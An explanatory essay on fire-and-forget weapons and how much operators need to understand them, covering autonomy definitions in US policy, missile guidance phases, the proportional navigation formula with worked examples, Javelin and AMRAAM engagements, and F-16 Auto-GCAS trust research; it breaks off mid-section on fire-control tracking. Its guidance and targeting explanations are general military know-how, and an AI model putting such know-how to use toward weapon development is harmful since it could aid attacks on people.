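# Fire-and-forget weapons and how much their operators need to understand

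## What is a fire-and-forget weapon, and how much does it decide for itself?

A fire-and-forget weapon is a guided weapon that completes its attack after launch with no further input from the operator. Most are missiles, but some are torpedoes or glide bombs. Each has a seeker, made up of a sensor and processor that detect and follow the target, and fins or other controls that steer the weapon toward whatever the seeker is following. Armed forces have used such weapons in combat since 1943. Their crews learn how to use them and when not to, but very few crew members could explain the electronics or software inside.

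The American Javelin anti-tank missile is a familiar example. A soldier searches for vehicles through the launcher's thermal sight, which forms a picture from heat. The soldier judges whether a vehicle is an enemy tank and whether it is in range, and decides whether to attack it. To attack, the soldier closes a set of brackets around the tank's image and waits for the missile's seeker to lock on. The soldier also chooses whether the missile flies straight at the tank or up and over it to strike the thinner armour on top. Pulling the trigger ejects the missile from its tube, and the main motor lights a short distance away. After that, the soldier has nothing more to do for that shot and can take cover.

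The missile follows the image it locked onto, calculates steering corrections and detonates when it arrives. It does not check whether the target is a tank, belongs to the enemy or is worth attacking, so if the soldier locks onto a tractor, the missile will fly to the tractor.

"Decide" is therefore a loose word for what happens on board. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argue that machines only execute processes and that people alone make decisions in the sense that matters to ethics and law. On that view, the soldier made every decision in the Javelin firing and the missile carried out one task.

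### Who does what in an engagement

Military writers describe an attack as a chain of steps, called the "kill chain" or "detect-to-engage sequence". One common American version is find, fix, track, target, engage, assess. A simpler list of six steps is enough to compare four kinds of weapon.

| Step | Wire-guided | Laser-guided | Fire-and-forget | Target-searching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Operator | Operator | Operator | Weapon |
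| Identify | Operator | Operator | Operator | Weapon, by matching against stored target types |
| Select | Operator | Operator | Operator | Weapon, within limits that people set |
| Launch | Operator | Operator | Operator | Operator, before any of the steps above |
| Guide | Operator, through the wire | Weapon, toward a laser spot that a person holds on the target | Weapon | Weapon |
| Hit | Weapon's fuze | Weapon's fuze | Weapon's fuze | Weapon's fuze |

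The operator of a wire-guided missile must keep the sight on the target until impact, while corrections travel to the missile along a thin wire. This exposes the operator for the whole flight, but it also lets them steer the missile away if the target turns out to be an ambulance. A laser-guided weapon steers itself, but someone in the launching aircraft or on the ground still has to keep the laser on the target. Robert Work, a former US deputy secretary of defense, nevertheless counts laser-guided weapons as fire-and-forget in *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (2021). Pentagon policy treats them as manually guided, which fits the definition above better.

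A fire-and-forget missile takes over the guidance and leaves the first four steps to people. A target-searching weapon also finds its own targets, within an area, a time limit and a list of permitted target types that its operators set. Work points out that this changes the order of events as well. A Javelin's operator chooses a target before activating the weapon, whereas the operator of a searching weapon activates it before the target is chosen, and nobody may be watching when that choice is made.

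Which steps a machine performs matters more than how many. Lundgren and Wood recommend describing particular functions as autonomous, rather than whole systems. They are much less worried about a machine that tracks a vehicle a person has already identified than about one that finds the vehicle and hands it to a person to track.

### Semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons

US policy classifies weapons mainly by whether the weapon or an operator selects the target. The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), or Directive 3000.09, counts a weapon system as autonomous if, once activated, it can choose and attack targets without further operator input. A semi-autonomous weapon system is meant to engage only individual targets, or "specific target groups", that an operator has selected.

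The directive names fire-and-forget munitions as semi-autonomous, on the condition that the crew's tactics and procedures make it as likely as possible that only the selected targets will be inside the seeker's "acquisition basket" when the seeker switches on. The basket is the patch of ground, sea or sky where the seeker can pick something up. The condition matters most for missiles that switch on their seekers near the end of their flight to the target area. The category therefore depends partly on how people use the missile. An anti-ship missile is semi-autonomous when a crew fires it at a lone warship in open water, but it selects its own target if the crew fires it into a busy strait in the hope that something suitable turns up.

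A "specific target group" is a discrete set of objects, such as one particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a type of target, such as a model of tank. The weapon can still select individual targets within the group. The CBU-105, a bomb that US forces used in Iraq in 2003, glides over a group of armoured vehicles and releases 40 small munitions known as "skeets". Each skeet selects its own vehicle with laser and infrared sensors, but the Pentagon classes the weapon as semi-autonomous because a person chose the group.

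It is unclear exactly what the term covers. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm on its way to attack a tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered. The Pentagon's directive does not make clear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

None of these definitions mentions how advanced the software is. CAPTOR, a moored torpedo that the US Navy fielded in 1979, listened for submarines and attacked whichever one matched its stored sound pattern, and Work classes it as autonomous. The quadcopters that Ukraine sent against Russian airfields in June 2025 carried far more advanced software. They could adjust their flight path after losing the radio link and used onboard computer vision to identify and prioritise targets. But operators chose the final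 target groups on their screens, so on the American definition the drones are closer to the Javelin than to CAPTOR.

Policy can also limit a weapon to less autonomy than its software allows. According to Just Security, the Altius drones of the US company Anduril can carry out a whole attack by themselves, but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still makes the final decision on each target.

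The reason for drawing the line at selection is the directive's stated purpose of reducing unintended engagements, meaning attacks on people or objects that the operator did not mean to attack. Work considers that risk higher when a weapon picks its own targets. But the label is of limited help in judging what operators understand, because it shows who chose the target but not whether that person can foresee what the weapon will do next.

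### In, on and out of the loop

Academic and press writing often uses different terms, based on the human's relation to a decision "loop". With a human in the loop, the system performs a task and then waits for a person to act before it continues. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can stop it. Under the US directive, a supervised weapon of this kind is still autonomous. With a human out of the loop, nobody can step in after activation.

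Just Security roughly equates "in the loop" with semi-autonomous weapons and "on the loop" with operator-supervised ones. But a soldier firing a Javelin is in the loop when selecting the target and launching the missile, then out of it for the entire flight, so "in the loop" means little without specifying which step it refers to.

Official usage adds to the confusion. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026, and NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report, quotes the doctrine's description of "human in the loop" systems as ones "in which a human initiates actions". A Javelin clearly fits that description, and so would a searching weapon if launching it counts as the action. The first edition of the US directive, from 2012, also did not require a human in or on the loop throughout an attack. Work describes that edition as setting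 broad policies and a process by which senior officials approve or refuse new uses of autonomy. The 2023 edition keeps a similar senior review.

### Are homing missiles merely automatic?

Some analysts distinguish autonomous weapons from automatic ones by whether they can adapt, rather than by whether they select targets. Federico Borsari, writing for CEPA, a policy institute, calls traditional homing munitions automatic because they follow a fixed sequence against a predefined kind of target, which makes their behaviour predictable. Autonomous weapons, he says, sense their surroundings and adapt, so the same input can lead to different outputs.

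The two approaches differ on the Harpy, an Israeli munition that can circle for up to nine hours, searching for a transmitting radar to attack. Just Security considers it arguably autonomous under the Pentagon's definition. Borsari considers it predictable, because a human sets the search area and radio frequencies beforehand and the weapon cannot learn or change its rules.

Borsari's test has some appeal for anyone interested in what operators can foresee, because it directly concerns predictability. But a fixed program gives predictable results only in predictable surroundings. The Harpy's rule is simple, but knowing it does not let an operator predict which radar will be transmitting in the seventh hour or who will be standing next to it. Borsari concedes that a risk of collateral damage remains.

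It is also hard to say where "automatic" ends and "autonomous" begins. In a November 2026 draft, Lundgren and Wood find no broadly agreed definition of an autonomous weapon after more than a decade of UN talks. They treat autonomy as a sliding scale, with simple mechanical devices at one end, and sort existing definitions into two groups. Under the "standard" view, shared by the Pentagon, the International Committee of the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, the only test is whether a weapon can select and engage targets without human input, so purely mechanical devices can qualify as well as AI-enabled ones. "Demanding" views add further conditions. British doctrine once required an autonomous system to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and one academic definition requires a weapon to change its own internal states in pursuit of a goal.

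Lundgren and Wood criticize both views. The standard view is so broad that it includes anti-radiation missiles, missile interceptors and landmines. Anything that met the demanding definition would automatically be illegal, they argue, because no military could test a weapon well enough to use it lawfully if it rewrites its own rules. They propose staying close to the standard wording and adding labels for the level of autonomy, the functions involved and the type of target, as each debate requires. This seems the most workable approach, although it leaves open which labels should have legal consequences.

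Governments are not close to settling the matter either. A UN expert group agreed on a definition in 2026 that largely follows the American one. The review conference in Geneva that November decided only to continue work for another two years, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). In Washington, a presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered the Pentagon to update its directive within 90 days. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* recommends that the update go beyond individual weapons and treat the software-run kill chain as a weapon system. Lundgren and Wood were still quoting the directive's 2023 wording in November.

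### From Fido to the Javelin

The weapons are much older than the dispute about what to call them. The first one the United States mass-produced, an air-dropped torpedo called the Mk 24 "Fido", entered combat in May 1943. It used hydrophones (underwater microphones) around its midsection to home in on the noise of German submarines. The Bat, a glide bomb with its own radar, went into action against ships in 1945. The AIM-9 Sidewinder, an air-to-air missile that homes in on heat, followed in 1958. Laser-guided weapons arrived during the Vietnam War. Satellite-guided weapons, which fly to a set of coordinates without sensing the target, arrived from the 1991 Gulf War onward. The Javelin entered US service in 1996.

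Accuracy drove much of this. By Work's figures, half of the bombs that US aircraft dropped over Germany in the Second World War landed more than 3,300 feet from their targets, while guided weapons now miss by tens of feet or less on average. Work concludes that eight decades of use have shown weapons with autonomous functions to be effective, reliable and safe when a human starts the attack. Work is a former Pentagon leader, and the combat record behind this conclusion comes largely from weapons whose targets people had already chosen. The United States never used some of its searching weapons in combat and never fielded others.

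Throughout this history, crews relied on devices without understanding how they worked inside. A crew dropping a torpedo that homes on noise needs to know what else in the water is making noise, but not how the torpedo's amplifier works. The first is knowledge of behaviour, which covers what a system will do, when it works, when it fails and how to stop it. The second is knowledge of mechanism, which covers how the system's hardware, rules or software work.

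A person can know how a weapon will behave without knowing how it works, or the reverse. A Javelin gunner can know that the seeker needs a target that stands out from its background, and that the missile can't be called back, without knowing how the processor compares one image with the next. The engineer who wrote the tracking code may not know how it handles a tank beside a burning truck until someone tests it. The Department of Defense directive similarly calls for controls that trained operators can readily understand and technology that "relevant personnel" can explain.

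The division matters more as weapons use more AI, because AI can make a weapon's behaviour harder to predict and to explain. One argument is that operators can use such a weapon responsibly without being able to explain its behaviour, because they already do so with other weapons.

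## How does a missile guide itself to a target after launch?

A guided missile steers by feedback. Its sensors measure where the target is, a computer works out which way to turn, and the fins turn the missile. This loop repeats until impact, so unlike an unguided rocket, the missile can correct for a gust of wind, an aiming error or a target that moves.

*Guest Editor's Introduction* (Palumbo, 2010), an overview of homing missiles from the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, describes every guided missile in service as a version of this loop. The computing usually has three parts. A filter estimates the target's position and motion from the seeker's noisy measurements. A formula called a guidance law turns that estimate into a steering command. An autopilot then moves the fins to carry out the command and keeps the missile stable.

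### The phases of flight

Before launch, the launcher's sensors and computers, together called fire control, track the target, determine whether the missile can reach it and load the missile with the data it needs. The flight has up to three phases, and the missile has different information in each.

During the boost phase, just after launch, the motor brings the missile up to speed. Many missiles cannot yet detect the target, so they steer by inertial navigation. Accelerometers measure changes in speed and gyroscopes measure turns. The computer adds these changes to a known starting point to keep a running estimate of the missile's position. This method needs no outside signal, but small measurement errors add up during the flight. Satellite navigation can correct them with a new measurement of the missile's position.

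Neither method locates the target. Someone can load a bridge's coordinates before launch, but ships and aircraft move, so a missile fired at one needs fresh information about it.

In the midcourse phase, this information comes from outside the missile. A seeker has a limited range, so on a long shot another sensor, such as the radar of the launching ship or aircraft, tracks the target while the missile flies toward a predicted intercept point. Palumbo, Blauwkamp and Lloyd (2010) warn in *Basic Principles of Homing Guidance* that this prediction is highly prone to error, because it depends on assumptions about how the target will move. The launcher may therefore send updates during the flight. A distant sensor is rarely accurate enough to steer the missile all the way to a hit, so it is used to bring the missile close to the target, pointing the right way and with plenty of speed left.

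The terminal phase starts when the missile's own seeker takes over, anywhere from tens of seconds to a few seconds before impact. The seeker's measurements improve as the distance shrinks, which is why Palumbo rates homing as more accurate than any other form of guidance. A missile that scatters fragments can miss slightly and still destroy its target, but one that relies on the force of the collision has almost no margin for error.

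Some missiles skip the first two phases and home from the moment they leave the launcher, but every precision-guided missile has a terminal phase.

### What the seeker detects

Seekers fall into three groups, according to where the energy they detect comes from.

| Seeker | Source of the energy | What it can measure | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | The target's own heat or radio emissions | Direction, but not readily distance or closing speed | Javelin |
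| Semi-active | A radar or laser beam that someone else points at the target | Direction and, with some radars, closing speed | Laser-guided bomb |
| Active | A transmitter inside the missile | Direction and, in many designs, distance and closing speed | AMRAAM |

With a semi-active seeker, the person or system aiming the beam largely determines which object the missile follows. Once a passive or active seeker is following an object, no outside person or system marks the target for it.

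The Javelin's seeker is a thermal camera. When the gunner frames the target, the missile stores that part of the picture as a reference. The tracking software searches each new frame for the area that best matches the reference, comparing appearance, shape and movement. If that area has drifted away from the aim point, the software calculates a correction. It then replaces the reference with the latest view, because the target looks very different from above and at close range than it did from the gunner's position.

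An active radar seeker sends out radio waves and detects their echo from the target. The echo's delay gives the distance, and the shift in its frequency gives the closing speed. The transmitter adds weight and cost, and because a missile has limited power, active homing is usually confined to the last part of the flight.

Both kinds of seeker follow a signature, which is a pattern of heat or of reflected radio waves. Neither of these tracking methods establishes what the object is. (Some newer drones carry software trained to recognise types of object, which raises different questions.)

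### Locking on before or after launch

A seeker locks on when it picks out one object and starts to follow it. Whether this happens before or after launch makes a large difference to the operator.

If the seeker locks on before launch, the operator can check what it has locked onto. The Javelin's launcher displays the seeker's image with brackets and crosshairs over it. They flash while the gunner is aiming and turn solid when the seeker locks on. The gunner can then confirm that the missile is following the object they identified, and start again if it is not, but cannot confirm that the lock will hold until impact.

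If the missile locks on after launch, the operator has to predict what the seeker will detect when it switches on, because the missile has not yet reached that point in its flight. Before launch, the operator can confirm that fire control has a steady track, that there are good reasons to think the track is an enemy, that the target is within range and that the missile reports itself ready.

The prediction will be wrong by some amount, and Palumbo and colleagues split this error into two parts. The part along the line between missile and target makes the missile arrive early or late but does not cause a miss. The part across that line causes a miss unless the missile corrects its course after the seeker takes over. A large enough error could also leave the target outside the area the seeker can cover.

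Other objects near the target are a separate problem. A missile has room only for a small radar antenna, which produces a wide beam, and Palumbo and colleagues note that such a radar cannot separate two closely spaced objects until very late in the flight. This is one practical reason for the Pentagon's condition that only the selected targets should be in the seeker's basket when it switches on. A gunner using lock-on before launch can check whether the seeker has the right object, but a crew using lock-on after launch has to establish beforehand that nothing else is nearby for the seeker to find.

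### The steering formula

Once the seeker is following a moving target, the missile should fly to where the target will be. Pointing its nose at the target and chasing it is less efficient, because the missile ends up curving in behind. The most common way to intercept the target is a rule called proportional navigation, which doesn't require the missile to calculate where they will meet.

The rule depends on the line of sight, the straight line from the missile to the target. Sailors have long used the same idea to avoid collisions. If another ship gets closer but stays on the same compass bearing, the two ships will collide. If the bearing changes steadily, one will pass ahead of the other.

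The target's motion relative to the missile has one part along the line of sight, which changes the line's length, and another across it, which turns the line. If the line's direction in space stays constant, the second part is zero and all the relative motion changes the distance. If the distance is shrinking, it must eventually reach zero, and the missile hits the target. The missile may be pointing well ahead of the target the whole time.

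A missile can therefore steer by measuring how fast the line is turning and accelerating sideways to stop it. Proportional navigation sets the size of that acceleration:

**a = N × Vc × (rate of turn of the line of sight)**

- *a* is the sideways acceleration that the formula commands, at right angles to the line of sight, in metres per second squared.
- *N* is the navigation constant, a plain number that the designers choose. It must be greater than 2.
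- *Vc* is the closing speed, the rate at which the distance between missile and target is shrinking, in metres per second.
- The *rate of turn* is in radians per second. One radian is about 57 degrees.

Suppose N is 4, the closing speed is 1,000 metres per second and the line of sight is turning at 0.01 radians (a little over half a degree) per second. The commanded acceleration is 4 × 1,000 × 0.01 = 40 metres per second squared, or about four times the acceleration due to gravity (4 g).

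Such a slow turn calls for a strong response when the target is far away. At 5 kilometres, the turn means that the target is moving across the line of sight at 5,000 × 0.01 = 50 metres per second. With five seconds to impact, the missile would miss by about 250 metres without a correction.

N has to exceed 2 because the line between two objects on course to pass each other turns faster as they get closer, just as a distant train seems to crawl but sweeps past anyone standing on the platform. Palumbo and colleagues derive equations in which this speeding-up corresponds to an acceleration of 2 × Vc × the rate of turn. The missile's correction has to be larger than that for the line to stop turning. With N at 4 and a target flying straight at a constant speed, the rate of turn falls in proportion to the square of the time remaining. In the same example, halfway through the last five seconds,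 the rate is down to 0.0025 radians per second and the command has dropped from 4 g to about 1 g. The missile does most of its hard turning early, which leaves it some capacity to respond to unexpected changes late in the flight.

These figures are for a missile that responds instantly and perfectly. A real missile responds with a delay, its sensors are noisy, and its target may turn. The feedback loop corrects much of the resulting error, because an error from any cause makes the line of sight turn again, which produces a new correction.

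The formula uses only two measurements, the closing speed and the rate of turn. Many radar seekers can measure both. An infrared seeker cannot readily measure closing speed, so the missile must get it from another source, such as the launcher. The value need not be exact. If it is 20% too low, a missile with N set to 4 behaves as though N were 3.2, which is still above 2.

Palumbo and colleagues say the method has lasted because of this simplicity, and describe it as reliable and robust over some 50 years of use. By the mid-1970s engineers had realised that it could be less effective against faster and more agile targets, and they developed newer guidance laws, some of which use more information about the target's motion. Palumbo notes that many missiles still use proportional navigation or a close variant.

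### A Javelin engagement

*Javelin Antitank Missile System*, an assessment by the Pentagon's operational test office (DOT&E), gives the Javelin's range as 2,500 metres. The gunner searches with a wide view, then switches to a magnified one to identify the vehicle.

The gunner then switches on the missile's seeker, which needs several seconds to cool to its working temperature. The seeker's picture shows less detail than the launcher's main thermal sight. The designers could accept this because the gunner uses the picture only to lock on and should already have identified the vehicle.

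The gunner locks on and then fires. At 2,000 metres the flight takes about 14 seconds. In top-attack mode the missile climbs to about 160 metres and dives, while in direct mode it rises to about 60 metres. The onboard software shapes the path according to the range, and the seeker stays pointed at the target throughout, so the missile doesn't depend on anyone else's sensor in midcourse.

The gunner has to choose the right flight path, but can do so without knowing how the software works. For example, a missile that dives on a tank parked under a bridge will hit the bridge, so the gunner needs to notice the bridge and select direct mode.

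A better launcher can help operators identify targets. In early 2022, soldiers and marines in Alabama compared the existing launch unit with a lighter one that had better cameras. According to DOT&E's initial observations, the new unit let them detect and identify vehicles faster and from farther away.

### An AMRAAM engagement

The AIM-120 AMRAAM is a radar-guided air-to-air missile carried by American and many allied fighters. Its targets are often too far away for the pilot to see. The pilot uses electronic identification, reports from other aircraft and the rules in force to judge that a track on the aircraft's radar display is hostile, then selects it. Air Combat Command's *AIM-120 AMRAAM* (2022), a US Air Force fact sheet, describes how the aircraft sends targeting data to the missile through a cable before launch.

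When fired at long range, the missile first uses inertial navigation to head for the target. According to NAVAIR, the US Navy's aviation systems command, the launching aircraft sends updated target information by data link during this stage. When the target comes within range of the missile's own radar, the missile switches to guiding itself. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *AIM-120 Advanced Medium-Range Air-to-Air Missile (AMRAAM)* lists satellite-assisted guidance and updated data links among the features of the AIM-120D, one of the latest versions, whose newest configuration entered service in March 2024.

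The updates matter because a target fighter flying at 300 metres per second covers 3 kilometres in ten seconds. If it turns just after the last update, it could be kilometres from the predicted point when the missile arrives. If the launching pilot breaks off early, the missile must rely on an increasingly outdated prediction.

Air Combat Command calls this a "launch and leave" missile, and the usual term is fire-and-forget. On a long shot, these descriptions are strictly true only of the last stage. During the earlier stage, the pilot does not steer the missile, but the aircraft has to keep tracking the target if the updates are to continue. After the missile's radar takes over, the pilot can turn away or deal with other targets. At short range, the pilot can do this much sooner because the missile can find the target almost at once. The U.S. Navy's fact file more carefully describes the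 missile as "less dependent" on the aircraft's fire control.

The AMRAAM pilot can also verify less than the Javelin gunner, who sees the target through the missile's seeker before firing. The pilot sees a symbol on a display, and the missile's radar later locks onto an echo near the target's predicted position. The pilot can be almost certain that the symbol and the echo represent the same aircraft only if the pilot's own aircraft has tracked the target well and nothing else is flying close to it.

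### The launch envelope

A missile can hit a target only from certain distances and directions, which together make up its launch envelope. Several physical limits shape it. The motor burns out, and the missile then coasts and slows down. The seeker has a limited detection range for each kind of target. The missile can turn only so hard, because a tighter turn would overstress its structure at low altitude, and the thin air at high altitude gives its fins and body less to push against. If the guidance law commands a harder turn just before impact than the missile can make, the missile may miss by a wide margin. The envelope also has a minimum range, because the missile needs time to clear the launcher, arm itself and turn onto its course.

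A Javelin gunner can memorise the missile's range limits. The minimum is 65 metres in direct mode and 150 metres in top-attack mode, and the maximum is 2,500 metres with the launcher that DOT&E described. The gunner also has to check that nothing blocks the missile's path.

An air-to-air missile's envelope changes from moment to moment. Suppose a missile can fly 36 kilometres in 40 seconds before it becomes too slow to be useful, and the target is flying at 300 metres per second. If the target is approaching, it will fly 12 kilometres toward the missile in that time, so the pilot can fire from 48 kilometres away. If it is flying directly away, the limit is 24 kilometres. Height and speed at launch also change these limits. No pilot could work this out in combat, so the aircraft's computer does it continuously and shows the result next to the target's current range.

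Such a display is possible because the guidance law is fixed and has few inputs, so the same measurements always produce the same command. Engineers can simulate many launches in advance, find where the missile starts to miss, and reduce the results to a table or a pair of marks on a screen. They need to simulate and test because the equations of motion are hard to solve on paper, even for this simple law. Pilots can use the results without knowing the mathematics, since seeing that the target is inside the marks gives them the useful part of what the engineers know about range and turning ability.

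The envelope's edges, however, depend on what the designers expected a target to do, so a target that turns harder than expected may escape from well inside them. The envelope also describes what the missile can reach, not how often it hits, which has to be determined from test firings and combat records.

The envelope applies to whatever object the seeker is following. Proportional navigation works as well against an airliner as against a bomber, because the formula contains no information about what the target is. Seekers have sometimes followed the wrong object, but even one that works perfectly can't correct the mistake if a person has already chosen the wrong target. Work cites an analysis of combat in Afghanistan in which misidentified targets accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused. People, rather than machines, made most of those identifications.

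## What do autopilots and fire-control systems do without the operator?

An autopilot steers by the same kind of feedback as a guided missile, but for hours and with a pilot at the controls. A fire-control system aims and launches weapons, and in some air defences it also selects the targets. Operators can usually step in, but this helps only if they notice a mistake in time to correct it.

### Loops and modes

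A typical autopilot has two feedback loops, one inside the other. The inner loop holds the aircraft's attitude: its pitch (how far the nose points up or down) and bank (how far the wings tilt). Many times a second, it compares the measured attitude with the target and moves the control surfaces to remove any difference, so it starts correcting almost as soon as a gust tips a wing.

The outer loop holds a height, a heading or a route by changing the inner loop's target. Suppose a pilot sets a height of 10,000 feet when the aircraft is at 9,800. The outer loop raises the target pitch, perhaps by two degrees, and the inner loop holds the nose there. As the aircraft approaches 10,000 feet, the outer loop lowers the target pitch until the aircraft is level at that height. Headings work the same way, with bank instead of pitch. To follow a route, the computer also compares the aircraft's position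 with a line on the map and works out which heading leads back to the line.

Some aircraft need a computer even when the autopilot is off. The F-16's designers made it unstable on purpose, as NOWnews' *F16V失事2／F-16保命「防撞地系統」是什麼？* (2026) explains, so its control surfaces need constant small adjustments. The pilot's stick sends electrical signals to a flight computer, which moves the surfaces. An F-16 pilot flying by hand therefore still relies on a feedback loop that few pilots could describe in detail.

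An autopilot's mode determines what it holds constant. In altitude-hold mode, it holds the aircraft's height. In vertical-speed mode, it holds a rate of climb or descent, and on many aircraft it will descend past the height the pilot intended unless the pilot has also set a height for levelling off. Some modes change automatically. For example, when a climbing aircraft reaches the selected height, the autopilot switches from climbing to holding that height.

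The pilot chooses the modes and target values on a panel. A strip on the main display lists the active modes and any set to engage later, while the other instruments show what the aircraft is doing. The pilot can change a setting at any time, or press a button on the controls to disconnect the autopilot and fly by hand. On many aircraft, a firm push on the controls also disconnects it.

An autopilot will hold a setting even if it is a bad one. If the pilot selects a height below the next ridge, a basic autopilot will fly the aircraft into the ridge. Accident investigators call this "controlled flight into terrain", meaning that a working aircraft hits the ground because the pilot is unaware of the danger or cannot avoid it. *GA Safety Group Highlights Automation Risks in CFIT Accidents* (Walsh, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a US safety committee for private and other non-airline flying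 warned that too much reliance on autopilots, along with fading hand-flying skills, can contribute to deaths in these crashes.

### The F-16's ground collision system

With the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto-GCAS), the pilot flies and the software monitors, which is the reverse of the usual arrangement. The software takes control if the aircraft is about to hit the ground. The US Air Force began using Auto-GCAS on F-16s in 2014.

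Fighter pilots can lose track of which way is up, concentrate too hard on a target, or pass out when a tight turn drains blood from the brain. Weber (2024), in *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS*, attributes 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths to controlled flight into terrain. A warning can't help a pilot who has passed out, and a blackout lasts 12 seconds on average, while recovery takes another 15, according to The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025).

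Warnings had also worked less well than hoped for pilots who were awake. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* (Niedober, Ho and colleagues, 2014) describes a Pentagon analysis from 2005–06 which found that the rate of these crashes had not changed despite numerous ground-warning systems. Pilots sometimes misread the warnings, and some switched the systems off because of false alarms.

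Auto-GCAS works in five steps, which it repeats throughout the flight:

1. The navigation system places the aircraft on a digital map of ground heights.
2. The software projects the aircraft's path, using a model of the recovery manoeuvre.
3. It draws a profile of the ground that the aircraft could reach.
4. It compares the path with the profile.
5. If they touch, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up at about 5 g, then hands control back once the aircraft is clear.

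The designers had to decide when the collision-avoidance system should step in, which was the hard part. They ranked three principles in order: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Avoiding a collision comes last because pilots would soon switch off a system that kept interrupting them.

To find out what counted as an interruption, the engineers had test pilots fly toward rising ground and pull up at their own comfort limit. The pilots then rated their anxiety, which helped the engineers tell whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they meant to. The engineers concluded from these flights that pilots would accept a recovery if it was hard and started no more than about 1.5 seconds before the last moment at which a hard pull-up would still clear the ground. The engineers call this interval the "nuisance budget".

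Earlier efforts had used height above the ground. Time works better because no single height suits both fast and slow descents. In 1.5 seconds, an aircraft descending at 200 metres per second loses 300 metres, while one descending at 50 metres per second loses 75. In two rescues over Nevada, the system took over at about 2,600 feet and 4,000 feet, according to Popular Science.

The 1.5 seconds also have to cover the system's own errors. The map, the position measurement and the model of the recovery are all slightly wrong, so the software starts the recovery earlier to leave a safety margin. If that margin exceeded 1.5 seconds, pilots would begin to notice recoveries they did not need.

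Auto GCAS works without any action from the pilot. As a recovery approaches, two chevrons on the head-up display move toward each other, and they meet when the system is about to act. The pilot can also override the system, according to the *Auto GCAS* page of Lockheed Martin, which developed it with NASA and the Air Force.

In May 2016, the automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS) on an F-16 saved a pilot who had passed out in a turn. The pilot, a foreign trainee with the call sign Ocho, was practising combat manoeuvres with an Arizona training squadron. His instructor, Major Luke O'Sullivan, repeatedly called "recover" over the radio. Ocho woke, saw the ground coming up fast and began to pull, but the aircraft had already started to roll upright. Thuloweit reports in *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor* that the squadron briefs its pilots on what the system does,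 but O'Sullivan admitted that he had not really thought about the lines of code behind it.

### How many aircraft has it saved?

The latest official total is from 2022, when the Air Force credited the system with saving 12 F-16s and three F-22s, according to The Aviationist. In early December 2026, while announcing that Israel would fit the system to its F-16s, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). The F-16 total has stayed at 12 for four years, so either the system saved no more F-16s or nobody updated the number.

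Popular Science's *How software saved a stealth fighter jet—and its pilot—from crashing in Alaska* reports that Lockheed Martin considers only one of the three F-22 incidents a definite save, while the Air Force Safety Center counts all three. The system works differently on the F-22 than on the F-16.

These totals do not show how often the system failed to act or acted unnecessarily. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* says the system can prevent 98% of such F-16 crashes, but that figure comes from designers' analysis of past accidents rather than the system's record in service. In tests that ended in 2010, the system performed 1,670 automatic pull-ups on 103 flights without a failure, according to Air Combat Command.

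Auto-GCAS also depends on other equipment. FlightGlobal's *Taiwan urges faster Auto-GCAS installation after F-16V disappears* describes how a Taiwanese F-16 disappeared off the island's east coast in January 2026, after its pilot reported that the mission computer had failed, leaving him unable to see his flight path or height. The aircraft did not have Auto-GCAS, and the loss renewed calls to install it. But a former F-16 instructor told NOWnews that Auto-GCAS would not have worked if the mission computer had failed, because it takes data from that computer. A pilot with Auto-GCAS needs to know about this dependence, but not how the two computers exchange data.

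### What pilots trusted, and why

Researchers studied pilots' trust in Auto-GCAS before and after it entered service. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues interviewed 15 experimental test pilots. The lack of false alarms contributed most to the pilots' trust. They also valued the system's reliability in tests, the warning from the chevrons, and a recovery manoeuvre that matched their own training.

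All four concern behaviour that a pilot can observe from the cockpit. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust* (Koltai, Ho and colleagues) also studied 15 test pilots, who had a median of two and a half years' experience of the system, and found another source of trust. Some pilots trusted Auto-GCAS more, even before flying with it, because they thought highly of the people who built it. Such regard is a reasonable substitute for knowing the mechanism if the pilots are good judges of the engineers. Test pilots work alongside those engineers, but most squadron pilots never meet them.

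When asked to choose from ten levels of automation, 65% of the test pilots chose a level at which the computer does the whole job and then tells the human what it did. Niedober and colleagues asked 15 engineers the same question, and 80% gave the same answer. Both groups were small and had helped to develop or test the system, so their answers are weak evidence of how squadron pilots would react.

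The Air Force therefore began a four-year field study at operational bases (Lachance, 2015, *AFOSR Study Evaluates Trust in Autonomous Systems*). After the first year of interviews with F-16 pilots, Ho, Sadler and colleagues concluded in *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (2017) that pilots generally trusted Auto-GCAS to an appropriate degree. The pilots remained somewhat sceptical, tended to blame faults on hardware, and gained confidence as they heard about lives it had saved. Most had little personal experience on which to base their trust; in an online survey of 142 operational fighter pilots, only about 12% reported that the system had ever activated on them.

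Lyons and colleagues worried that pilots might use the chevrons to judge how close to the ground they could safely fly, and take more risks as a result. Ho and colleagues likewise found that the cue could change how pilots fly on operations. The system's safety case assumes that having it doesn't change how pilots fly, so they need to understand both what it does and that it is a last resort.

### What a fire-control computer works out

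Fire control begins with tracking. A radar detects something at a certain distance and direction, and a moment later it makes several more detections. The computer must determine which detections came from the same object. For each object already detected, it predicts where the next detection should appear and checks for one nearby. After a few matches, it has a track, which includes the object's position, speed, heading and height.

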